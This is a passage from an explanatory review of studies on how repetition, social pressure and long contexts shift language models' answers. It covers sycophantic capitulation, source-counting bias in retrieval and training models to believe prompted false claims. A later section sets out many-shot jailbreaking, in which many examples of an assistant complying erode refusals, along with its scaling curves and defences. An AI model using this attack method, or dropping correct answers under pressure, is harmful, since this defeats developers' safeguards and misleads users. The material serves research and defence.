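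After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again as a multiple-choice item with a "don't know" option. They left this exchange out of the conversation so it couldn't affect later turns, and stopped as soon as the model chose a wrong answer. For one set of questions, they tried two kinds of falsehood: denying the correct answer and asserting a specific wrong one.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model had changed to wrong ones. The figures for the first statement are calculated from the ratios Xu and colleagues report between the first and fourth turns.

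| Model and falsehood | First statement | Three repeats | Three emotional appeals | Three credibility appeals | Three logical appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer denied | 9 | 13.7 | 28.0 | 45.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4, wrong answer asserted | 2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| ChatGPT, answer denied | 42 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| ChatGPT, wrong answer asserted | 27 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 48.5 | 58.7 |

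After the user had denied the correct answer once, three repeats misled GPT-4 on about another 5% of the questions, while three logical appeals misled it on about another 41%. GPT-4 was therefore swayed almost entirely by new arguments. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave up another 22% of its answers after repeats and 25% after logical appeals, so giving reasons made little difference. Repetition was not the most effective of the four strategies in any of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

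Even these modest effects of repetition may be overestimates. The test ended at the first wrong answer, so a model was counted as misled even if it would have returned to the right answer later. The study also had no comparison in which the user made neutral remarks for three turns. Finally, the phrase "I believe" reveals the user's opinion, so a model that changes its answer after three such messages may be responding to social pressure rather than to the familiarity of the claim.

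GPT-4 was almost immune to three repeats, whereas GPT-4o lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers when the number of copies rose from one to ten. The difference probably comes more from the format than from the models. In a conversation, the model replies after every turn and often rejects the claim, so its context contains its own rebuttals as well as the falsehood. The prompts with ten copies contained no rebuttals and no option to answer "don't know". Xu and colleagues also gave ChatGPT five or ten copies in a single prompt with an instruction to learn them, which misled it much more often than repeating the claim over ten turns did. The instruction may have caused part of that difference, but the same number of copies can have very different effects.

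Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, ran the same procedure on six somewhat newer models, though none was among the strongest of its time. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini resisted being misled 84.0% of the time and Llama 3.2-3B only 4.3%. These figures are averages across repetition and the three kinds of appeal, so they don't show how much repetition contributed. Repetition can't have contributed much for Llama 3.2-3B, since 82.5% of its changes came at the first persuasive turn, before the user had repeated anything.

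### Pressure and context without repetition

Users can sometimes talk a model out of a well-known fact without repetition or evidence. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) challenged 16 models on five facts, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that two plus two is four. The user appealed to a friendship with the model or raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything. For each fact, models gave it up or suspended judgement in some conversations. Some of the models available in February 2026 held out longer than those from October 2025.

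The study shows that such conversations exist but not how often they succeed. It also counts suspended judgement as giving way, and some of the models' concessions were weak. In one conversation, a model called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was fake but did not assert that it was. Still, social pressure alone can evidently produce an effect that a repetition experiment might attribute to repetition, especially if the repeated words come from an insistent user.

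*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that even passages on unrelated subjects made all five tested models more willing to accept false claims about wind energy. Acceptance rose by 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the group of claims, although none of the passages stated the claims or gave evidence for them. It rose by 14 points more for false claims than for true ones, but the models already accepted about 89% of the true ones, which left less room for an increase.

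An experiment on repetition therefore needs a comparison with equally long text that does not repeat the claim. Fastowski and Kasneci's unrelated sentence partly provides this, but they reported no results for ten copies of it. The meeting experiment in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* has a better comparison. Removing the messages that supported the false claim left 2% of answers false, while removing the same number of randomly chosen messages left 41% false. However, the agents had no prior knowledge of the participant's travel plans, so the result does not show how well repetition works against a known fact.

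### Ten rounds of discussion with GPT-5

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested stronger models with much more text. They define a belief shift as a change in how likely a model is to give answer y to question x once it has accumulated context c:

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty context. The same definition applies to behaviour, with y replaced by an action, such as choosing a software tool that favours one side of an issue.

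In the study's intentional conditions, a second model tries to change the first model's position, either in a debate or by one-sided persuasion with a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. In the non-intentional conditions, the model reads up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researches them online, without anyone trying to persuade it. It then answers survey questions on political issues.

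GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases after debate and in 72.7% after ten rounds of persuasion with facts. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases, respectively. Shifts were smaller when the models only read. Grok 4 had the highest rate in that setting, at 27.2%, and GPT-5's rate was 13.5%. After online research, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in only 1.7% of cases.

The 54.7% for GPT-5 comes from debates about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, not about known facts. The researchers had picked requests that one model in the pair accepted and the other refused. A good argument can justify changing one's mind on such questions. Each round could also bring new arguments, and in no condition did the second model merely repeat itself. The study therefore can't show how much of the 54.7%, if any, was due to repetition. Arguments and the pressure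 of an opponent that keeps disagreeing could account for all of it.

The timing of the shifts also gives little support to the idea that repetition caused them. In one-sided persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated beliefs mostly in the early rounds. But their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on, which could be due to either the growing number of arguments or continued pressure.

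Geng and colleagues tested whether particular sentences caused the shifts in the reading condition. They used a measure of similarity in meaning to find the sentences closest to each survey question and blanked out up to 200 of them. This did not consistently reduce the shifts. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83–90% of cases after reading conservative texts with these sentences blanked out. The overall slant of a long text may matter more than any claim it repeats, though a similarity measure can miss less obviously relevant sentences.

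### Going along with a claim or believing it

A model that gives a false answer may only be going along with the user or the prompt. Xu and colleagues saw this in ChatGPT, which agreed with the false claim at least once but still answered the separate multiple-choice question correctly in between a quarter and nearly half of its conversations, depending on the question set. They call this sycophancy. The separate question measures belief better than the reply to the user does, but the model still had the conversation in its context when it answered, so a wrong answer could also have been compliance.

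The effect of instructions also suggests that GPT-4o-mini can give in to persuasive arguments without being convinced by them. When Huang, Kwak and An told it to maintain correct answers against such arguments, its average resistance in one set of tests rose from 60% to 95%. If the arguments had convinced the model, the instruction should have helped much less, because the model would have regarded the false answer as correct. The same instruction raised the resistance of Llama 3.3-70B only from 13% to 39%.

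In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested whether models return to the correct answer after adopting a false one. They applied up to four turns of pressure (contradiction, confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority), stopping as soon as the model adopted the false answer. Llama 3.2 3B did so for 95.8% of the questions it had known, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 did so for 92.5%. When asked again later in the same conversation, the Qwen version gave the correct answer every time, but the Llama model did so only 8% of the time. A test that stopped at the first wrong answer would have missed this difference.

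The wording of the question had also changed, so the researchers ran a stricter comparison with the same final question throughout. Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the whole conversation in its context, and 42 when its context held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The correct answers were still available from its weights, but the conversation had kept the model from giving them. Removing only the pressure, which left the question and the model's own correct answer in context, raised the score only to 23. Being asked again may itself suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong, which is another reason to compare against neutral turns in repetition experiments.

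These studies measure what models answer, and a model may or may not believe a wrong answer it gives under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also examined models' internal activity. Researchers sometimes need a model to hold a false belief to test how it behaves, so they wanted to build one that would treat any claim in its prompt as something it already knew. Most of their experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The prompt had a specially marked place that stated one false claim, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995.

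The ordinary model rarely believed such claims, with a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions. In a separate test with 80 claims, it went along with the claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. When a user challenged it twice, it kept to the claim in only 0.6% of conversations. Slocum and colleagues had also found that models abandon beliefs supplied in a prompt when challenged.

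Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in a middle layer of the network affects the final output and translates that activity into words. They counted how many of the ten strongest words at each point were ones like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after the ordinary model read a false claim, the count averaged 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true one. The model agreed with some claims even though its internal activity still marked them as false.

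The researchers then trained the model on generated documents that took false claims for granted, with each document preceded by its claim in the marked place. They tested the model on claims that had not appeared in training. The belief rate on simple questions rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000. The count of falsity words fell to 0.013 for false claims, about the same as for true ones. A model trained this way kept to the claim after two challenges in 47% of conversations. The prompt still stated each claim only once, so the change came from training the model to treat that part of its prompt as knowledge.

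Sutradhar and Roger have doubts about their own measurements. They can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it believes a claim or has learned to follow whatever text appears in the marked place. They also added a training stage that rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning the prompt, which may have taught it to hide the source without making it believe the claims any more than before. The 0.86 figure was measured before that stage, but on test claims written by the same generator as the training claims.

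The Jacobian lens results are also inconclusive. Training also reduced the count of falsity words for false statements outside the marked place, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may have weakened the signal as well as changing what the model treats as true. Before the additional stage, claims with a lower count were no more likely to survive a challenge than claims with a higher one. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers followed the claim about 90% of the time after the same training, but no more than 20% of answers did so without citing the prompt, so most of the model's apparent belief was still compliance.

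## Copied passages against credible sources in retrieved documents

A model can check a user's claim about a well-known fact against what it learned in training. It often can't do this with claims in retrieved documents, because developers add retrieval largely to cover recent events, private records and obscure subjects. If the documents disagree, the model has to rely on other evidence, such as how credible each source is or how many documents support each answer. Counting documents works only if each writer checked the claim instead of copying it.

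### Models follow the majority of passages

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked models factual questions without any documents and recorded their answers, right or wrong. They then asked again with passages supporting the recorded answer, a different answer, or both. The table shows how often three of the models kept their recorded answer, as a percentage of the cases in which they chose one of the two answers.

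| Passages for the model's own answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

All three models gave an answer more often when more of the passages supported it. GPT-4 was the most likely to keep its own answer when most passages opposed it. It did so half the time when two passages opposed its answer and one supported it, as if the answer in its weights counted as about one more passage.

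In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B when they varied the mix from two true passages and no misleading ones to no true passages and two misleading ones. They call it majority rule. But each additional passage in these experiments added both more text and, apparently, another source, so the results can't show which of the two changed the models' answers.

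### Fictional people and invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, designed an experiment that separates them. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The tables in each pair differ in only one row. In one pair, a small business owner called Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 according to one table and on 14 August 1987 according to the other. The model must choose between the dates by answering with a single letter.

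Because Sarah Kim does not exist, a model has learned nothing about her that could favour either date. The researchers also checked that the altered values were as believable as the originals. When shown no sources, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time.

The sources are invented too, so that a model's training on real newspapers or agencies does not affect the result. They are government offices, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The models had between 3 and 72 billion weights.

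For each pair, the researchers measured the probability of answer A, scaled so that the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. They did this once without sources and once with a source named above each table. The source preference is the difference:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If this rises to 0.67 when a government office is named above that table and a social media user above the other, the model has a source preference of 12 percentage points for the government. Subtracting the original 0.55 removes any tendency to choose 1986 for other reasons. Many of the models also favoured either the first or the second table because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

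Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order was government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. The preference for higher circulation disappeared when the researchers labelled the same figures as article IDs, so it wasn't just a preference for large numbers.

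These preferences do not always match a model's answers to direct questions about credibility. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 it produced the opposite preference. A developer who wants to know how a model will treat conflicting documents therefore has to test it on them.

### Separating repeated text from additional sources

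Schuster and colleagues next set a government office against social media users and strengthened the users' side in three ways. In the first condition, the users' table appeared twice, under two different names. In the second, it appeared twice under the same name. In the third, it appeared once with two names above it. The table below gives the average change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one table from one user.

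| | Table shown once | Table shown twice |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 |
| Two users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Repeating the table without adding a user changed the preference by 30.0 points, while adding a user without repeating the table changed it by only 6.2. When the table appeared twice, putting a different name on the second copy added just 3.9 points. Averaged across conditions, repeating the table had an effect of about 29 points and adding a second user had an effect of about 5.

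All 13 models favoured the users' answer over the government's when the table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models generally still preferred the government's answer. This suggests that they responded mainly to the number of copies rather than the number of sources. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, just as a reprinted newspaper report adds none, so its effect is a clear case of repetition bias.

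Part of the effect may come from the position of the tables. Suppose a model always took its answer from the last table. With one table on each side, it would give the users' answer half the time, averaged over both orders. With the users' table shown twice, one of its copies would come last in two thirds of the orders, so the model would give the users' answer about 17 points more often. Position alone therefore can't explain an average change of 30 points.

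The condition with two names above one table also has a weakness. The type of source affected the models' answers, so they did use the headings, but they may have overlooked the second name. However, a second user also had only a small effect when each user had a separate table.

The models mostly favored the repeated table even when it had no source and the other table had one. The effect was stronger when neither table had a source, which suggests that a credible source weakens the effect of repetition but usually doesn't overcome it.

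In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to respond to the number of news outlets named, not the number of copies, though the smaller phi4 did respond to copies from one outlet. The two studies differ in format as well as models, so we can't conclude from them that stronger models generally ignore copies from one source.

### People also mistake one source for several

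Psychologists have found that people make similar mistakes when judging how widely an opinion is shared. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), 177 students read comments from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land, then estimated what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three comments from the same person and 72% after three comments from three different people.

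One person speaking three times therefore produced 9 of the 15 points that three people produced. Weaver and colleagues report that, across their experiments, a repeated voice had on average 90% of the influence of three voices. But that figure appears to be a ratio of the full estimates, such as 66% and 72%, rather than of the increases. By the same measure, a single comment has 79% of the influence of three people.

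The homeowner who spoke three times gave the same reason, outdoor recreation, in different words each time. A second experiment, with 305 students, used exact copies. Students read an email from one member of a fictional Belgian political party, printed either once or three times as though the email software had duplicated it. The two extra copies raised the students' average estimate of support within the party from 38% to 44%. The result held among the 271 students who correctly reported that the copies were identical and came from one person.

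This is the closest human counterpart to showing the same user's table twice. The 6-point increase is much smaller than the models' 30, but the comparison is rough because the students were estimating how popular an opinion was, not choosing between two facts, and they saw no opposing source.

Weaver and colleagues argue that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people take familiarity as a sign of popularity. To test this, they measured how quickly students recognised words related to the opinion, such as "tree" and "nature" for open land. Repetition sped up recognition, but controlling for recognition speed reduced the statistical link between repetition and estimates of the opinion's popularity only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.14. Either most of the effect has another cause or word recognition is a poor measure of familiarity.

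Another experiment gives better support. Repeating one person's call for a more moderate position on abortion raised students' estimates of support for that position within a fictional Belgian party from 43% to 63%. It had no reliable effect on their estimates for the US Republican Party, whose position they already knew. In a further experiment, Princeton students judged opinion on their own campus. One student's repeated comments did not sway them at first, but did after they spent five minutes reading an unrelated article. The researchers think the students still felt the opinion was familiar but had forgotten why. This kind of forgetting can't explain the models' mistake, because the source's name remains above every copy in the context.

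People can also overlook that several writers rely on one source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people read short news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all the optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

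Confidence in the economy, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 15 points higher in the group that read about four experts than in the third group, and 13 points higher in the group that read about one expert cited four times. Participants generally remembered which experts they had read about, so they had not simply missed the repetition. They may have assumed that journalists check their experts, which would make four citations of one expert worth more than a single citation. But the result was almost the same, with increases of 12 and 11 points, when the texts were essays by students with no expertise.

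In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources would be more believable than articles citing the same one. Among these participants, articles citing four different experts raised confidence by 20 points, and articles all citing the same expert raised it by 14. The 6-point gap was not statistically significant, but the comparison involved only 79 people, so these participants may still have discounted the shared source a little.

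People were much better at discounting copies when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Confidence rose by 23 points when the articles cited several witnesses, but by only 4 when they all cited the same one. Four reports of one sighting are obviously still one sighting, whereas four articles that cite one economist might include some of the writers' own judgement.

The two sets of human experiments correspond to different conditions in the study of models. The duplicated email resembles a table shown twice under one name. The articles that share an expert resemble tables from different users who may have copied each other. This case is harder for a reader because each text has its own author. Yousif and colleagues did not test several copies of an article under one name, so their results do not show that people respond to repeated text as strongly as the models did.

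### An instruction and a training method

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, ending with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This reduced repetition bias, and it usually had less effect when the majority came from two different users, as it should. But only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking of sources. The others still gave too much weight to repeated tables.

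The researchers then trained the smaller Gemma-3-4B to answer as it would have without the repetition. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's output. The teacher was an unchanged copy of Gemma, and the student was the same model with a small set of additional trainable weights.

Each training example had two versions, a prompt U with one table on each side and a prompt R in which one of those tables appeared twice. Training minimised this loss:

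L = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's, so that the student retains its preferences between sources. The second term compares the student's answer when the prompt repeats the table with the teacher's answer when it does not, and so penalises any change that the repetition causes.

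Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.6 when each table appears once. If the student gives that answer a probability of only 0.3 when the opposing table appears twice, the divergence in the second term is 0.19. If the student's probability is 0.55 instead, the divergence falls to 0.005.

The training examples used 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government offices and social media users as the sources. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs. The trained model was also instructed to assess the sources' credibility, so its results show the combined effect of training and instruction.

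| | Original model | Trained model with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition in that comparison | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repetition in that comparison | 33.2 | 7.2 |

In the comparison with no source, training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and preserved 72.5% of the original preference. Before training, one extra copy turned a 30-point preference for the government into a preference of about 16 points against it. After training, an extra copy reduced the preference for the government from 21.5 points to about 12. In the comparison with social media, repetition still reduced the trained model's preference from about 9 points to 2.

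A possible drawback of the method is that it teaches the model to ignore a repeated table, which is right for a copy but wrong for a second report from someone who checked the facts independently. After training, two users with a table each had an effect closer to that of two users who shared one table. That would be a mistake if the two users had worked separately. The training examples included repeated tables but no independent confirmations, so they didn't teach the model when a second report should count.

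In this experiment, a program could also have removed the bias by deleting duplicate tables. Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to find in real collections of documents, and that it would be a mistake to delete them regardless of source. If a newspaper and an anonymous user publish the same sentence, for example, the program could delete the newspaper's copy and keep the user's.

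### From tables to real search results

The main experiment forced the models to choose between two answers, although a careful reader with no other information might decline to choose. The researchers repeated the comparison of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 4%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest, 59% when the tables had no sources, which fell to 46% when they did. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 models. This test did not include repeated tables, so it remains unknown whether a second copy also makes models less likely to choose "Can't be answered".

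Longer documents do not seem to make models more cautious. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling (2025) placed three incompatible pieces of information in long texts and varied their position, repetition and layout. The models almost always gave a single answer without expressing doubt. Kurfali (2026) calls this conflict blindness and distinguishes it from hallucination, in which nothing in the context supports the answer. A user who checks the answer against one document may find that it matches and never learn that another contradicts it.

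*Whose Facts Win?* also gave its models no chance to reason, because it took their answers directly from the probabilities of the two letters. A model that writes out intermediate steps might notice that two tables are identical and have the same author. With some reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discounted copies almost perfectly in the puzzles of Shao and colleagues, though the prompts there identified the copies. The 30-point effect is therefore an estimate for open models from 2024 and 2025 answering immediately, and the newest models may do much better.

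Testing equally plausible claims probably makes repetition look more powerful than it would be on familiar subjects. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it, it kept its answer about 65% of the time overall, but about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects. Many copies of a false claim about a famous person have to overcome what the model learned in training. A false claim about a minor official or a new product has much less training to overcome, and few other documents may contradict it.

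## Many-shot jailbreaking, where examples are repeated instead of claims

In all the experiments so far, the repeated text stated a claim. A model's context can also contain many examples of a behaviour, such as questions followed by answers, and a model tends to continue the pattern. Developers rely on this in-context learning. For instance, if a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word without being told to. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability to get around a model's safety training. An attacker fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse, which makes the model more likely to comply with the next one.

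Short context windows once ruled out many-shot jailbreaking, but during 2023 the longest grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to millions. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the method on five 2023 models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On the tasks they tried, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently.

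### A curve with a slope and a floor

Counting harmful answers is a crude measure, because an answer can become much more likely before the model first gives it. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a particular unwanted answer. A certain answer has a surprise of 0, and an answer with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. If surprise falls from 12 to 9, the probability rises from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 8,000, which a researcher who only counted answers would probably miss.

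Average surprise fell with the number of examples, n, roughly as

surprise = C × n^(−α) + K

Surprise approaches K but never goes below it. With one example, surprise is C above K, and α sets how quickly more examples shrink that gap. With α = 0.5, four times as many examples halve the gap, since 4^(−0.5) = 1/2. The next table works this out for the invented values C = 4 and K = 1.

| Examples | Part above the floor | Surprise | Probability of the answer |
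|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5% |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 29% |

With this floor, the probability cannot exceed 37%. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, the real models gave the unwanted answer almost every time once they had enough examples, so the floor there must have been close to zero. Additional examples have diminishing returns, as repeated statements do for people.

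The same formula fitted six harmless sets of questions, including trivia and logic problems. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, in which case a developer could hardly remove one without damaging the other. But a shared curve is weak support for a shared mechanism, because they also derived such curves from two different mechanisms in a simplified mathematical model. The formula also describes surprise, and accuracy doesn't always follow the same curve. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples but 73% with 512.

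### Raising the start or flattening the slope

A defender can try to raise C or lower α, and the effects differ greatly. If α is 0.5 and safety training doubles C from 4 to 8, an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same surprise. If training instead halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs the square of the original number, so 16 examples become 256 and 64 become 4,096. If training lowers α to 0, adding examples has no effect.

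Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples still raised their likelihood at about the same rate. This held for both supervised finetuning, where the model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores given to its own answers. It also held when they trained the model to give harmless replies to attacks of up to ten examples. After enough supervised finetuning, examples of bad behaviour still had their usual effect, even though examples of good behaviour no longer made good behaviour more likely.

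A later study, which shared an author with the first, had better results with similar training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with attacks ending in a proper reply. They combined this with input sanitization, which strips a user's text of the special markers that normally show who is speaking. With sanitization in place, finetuning reduced the slope from 0.022 to 0.013 on one set of harmful requests. On three other sets of test conversations, more examples no longer made the unwanted answer more likely. At 48 examples, close to the limit of the model's context, finetuning nearly eliminated the failures, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

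The two studies may disagree because Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with as many as 65 examples, which gave their model practice at ignoring a long pattern. But they also used a different model, and its context was too short to test hundreds of examples. On the set where a slope remained, they projected that failures would begin at roughly 256 examples, which would need a context about four times as long as the model's.

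Other defences add text to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Anil and colleagues tried two of these against an attack with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%. Putting warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, though the researchers had not yet tested whether such warnings make the model less useful.

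Refusal examples may work better after the user's question than before it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that adding one refusal example after the question greatly reduced the success of attacks on two small open models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the models' general abilities held up.

Chen and colleagues got their idea from the models' internal activity. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a harmful question preceded by one example produced activity typical of harmful requests. As the number of examples before the same question rose to 16, the activity gradually moved into the region typical of harmless requests. The researchers interpret this drift as a temporary finetuning on the examples, which the added refusal partly reverses.

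The drift was measured, but the mathematics used to interpret it is less convincing. The central formula averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them, so twenty similar examples would move the activity no further than one unless the step size also grew. The formula for the defence also has a problem, because in models of this kind each token's activity depends only on the text before it, so an example placed after the question can't shift the question's activity. If the defence works, it must work by affecting the answer.

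Many products also run a separate filter that blocks unsafe text regardless of what the main model does. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that such filters remain almost entirely limited to short text, so they offer limited protection against many-shot prompts, which are long.

### What a repeated example tells a model

Many-shot jailbreaking, like the illusory truth effect, grows stronger with more repetition. But it repeats examples of what kind of answer comes next, rather than claims that something is true.

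A prompt might contain fifty trivia questions about fifty different animals, each with a wrong answer, followed by a question about what kind of animal a capybara is. A model that continues the pattern will answer wrongly, even though none of the examples mentioned capybaras. Repetition can't have made a false claim about capybaras familiar, because the examples repeated only the relation between questions and wrong answers. The model's credence that capybaras are rodents might not have changed. To continue the pattern, it has to give "rodent" a low probability in this text because that is the right answer.

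A refusal is even less like a belief about the world. A model can refuse to explain something it is able to explain, and examples of compliance give it no new facts about whether the request is harmful. Many-shot jailbreaking is therefore not an illusory truth effect, even where its effect grows with repetition along a similar curve.

Continuing the pattern in a many-shot prompt is a reasonable prediction, whereas repetition bias is a mistake in weighing evidence. Fifty wrong answers in a row are good evidence that the next answer in the same text will be wrong, and the model's original training rewarded predicting text. A second copy of a news report is poor evidence that the report is true. The fault in many-shot jailbreaking is that the model lets a pattern supplied by a user override the developer's rules.

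### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that examples help a model infer which kind of text from its training data the prompt belongs to. Each kind has a prior probability, and each example raises the probability of the kinds in which such an example is likely.

Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 that a conversation is one where the assistant complies with everything, and each example of compliance doubles those odds. Ten examples bring them to about even. If safety training cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs only about ten more examples. On this view, training that lowers the starting odds without changing how much each example raises them will delay the jailbreak but not prevent it, which is what Anil and colleagues observed.

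In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues turned the idea into a formula that predicts the probability of the next example. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. That training had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still raised the probability of unsafe text to its maximum.

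They also trained small models on artificial text from five equally common sources, so the correct priors were equal, and the formula recovered roughly equal priors. When they trained these models to favour one source, small amounts of supervised finetuning mostly changed the priors. Another method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed more of what the models had learned about each source. Safety training can therefore change more than the prior, at least in very small models.

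The Bayesian formula fits about as well as two alternatives, so its good fit does not show that models follow Bayes' rule. Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion weights, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for a power law like that of Anil and colleagues and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Arora and colleagues conclude only that the Bayesian account is compatible with what models do.

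Real models also learn more slowly than the simple calculation suggests, because later examples count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this by letting the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, N:

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−d)

Here b is the logarithm of the starting odds, γ is the strength of the first example, and d is the discount. With d = 0, every example counts the same. With d = 0.5, the total evidence grows as the square root of N. If the first example still doubles the odds, it takes about 100 examples to make starting odds of 1 to 1,000 even, and about 400 for odds of 1 to 1,000,000.

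The resulting curve is S-shaped. In the case that needs 100 examples, the probability of the new behaviour rises from about 3% after 25 examples to 97% after 225. A developer who tests a model with 25 examples could conclude that it is safe and badly underestimate the risk from longer prompts.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 128 yes-or-no answers that expressed an unusual outlook, such as that life has no meaning. They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity. In the formula, steering changes the starting odds, so it should shift the whole curve towards fewer or more examples without changing its shape. The predicted and observed tipping points correlated at 0.97. The "belief" in the study's title is the model's leaning towards one kind of answer, not its confidence that a claim is true. Nobody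 has shown that a model that gives nihilistic answers to fifty questions has become more convinced that life is meaningless.

### Text that makes itself more likely

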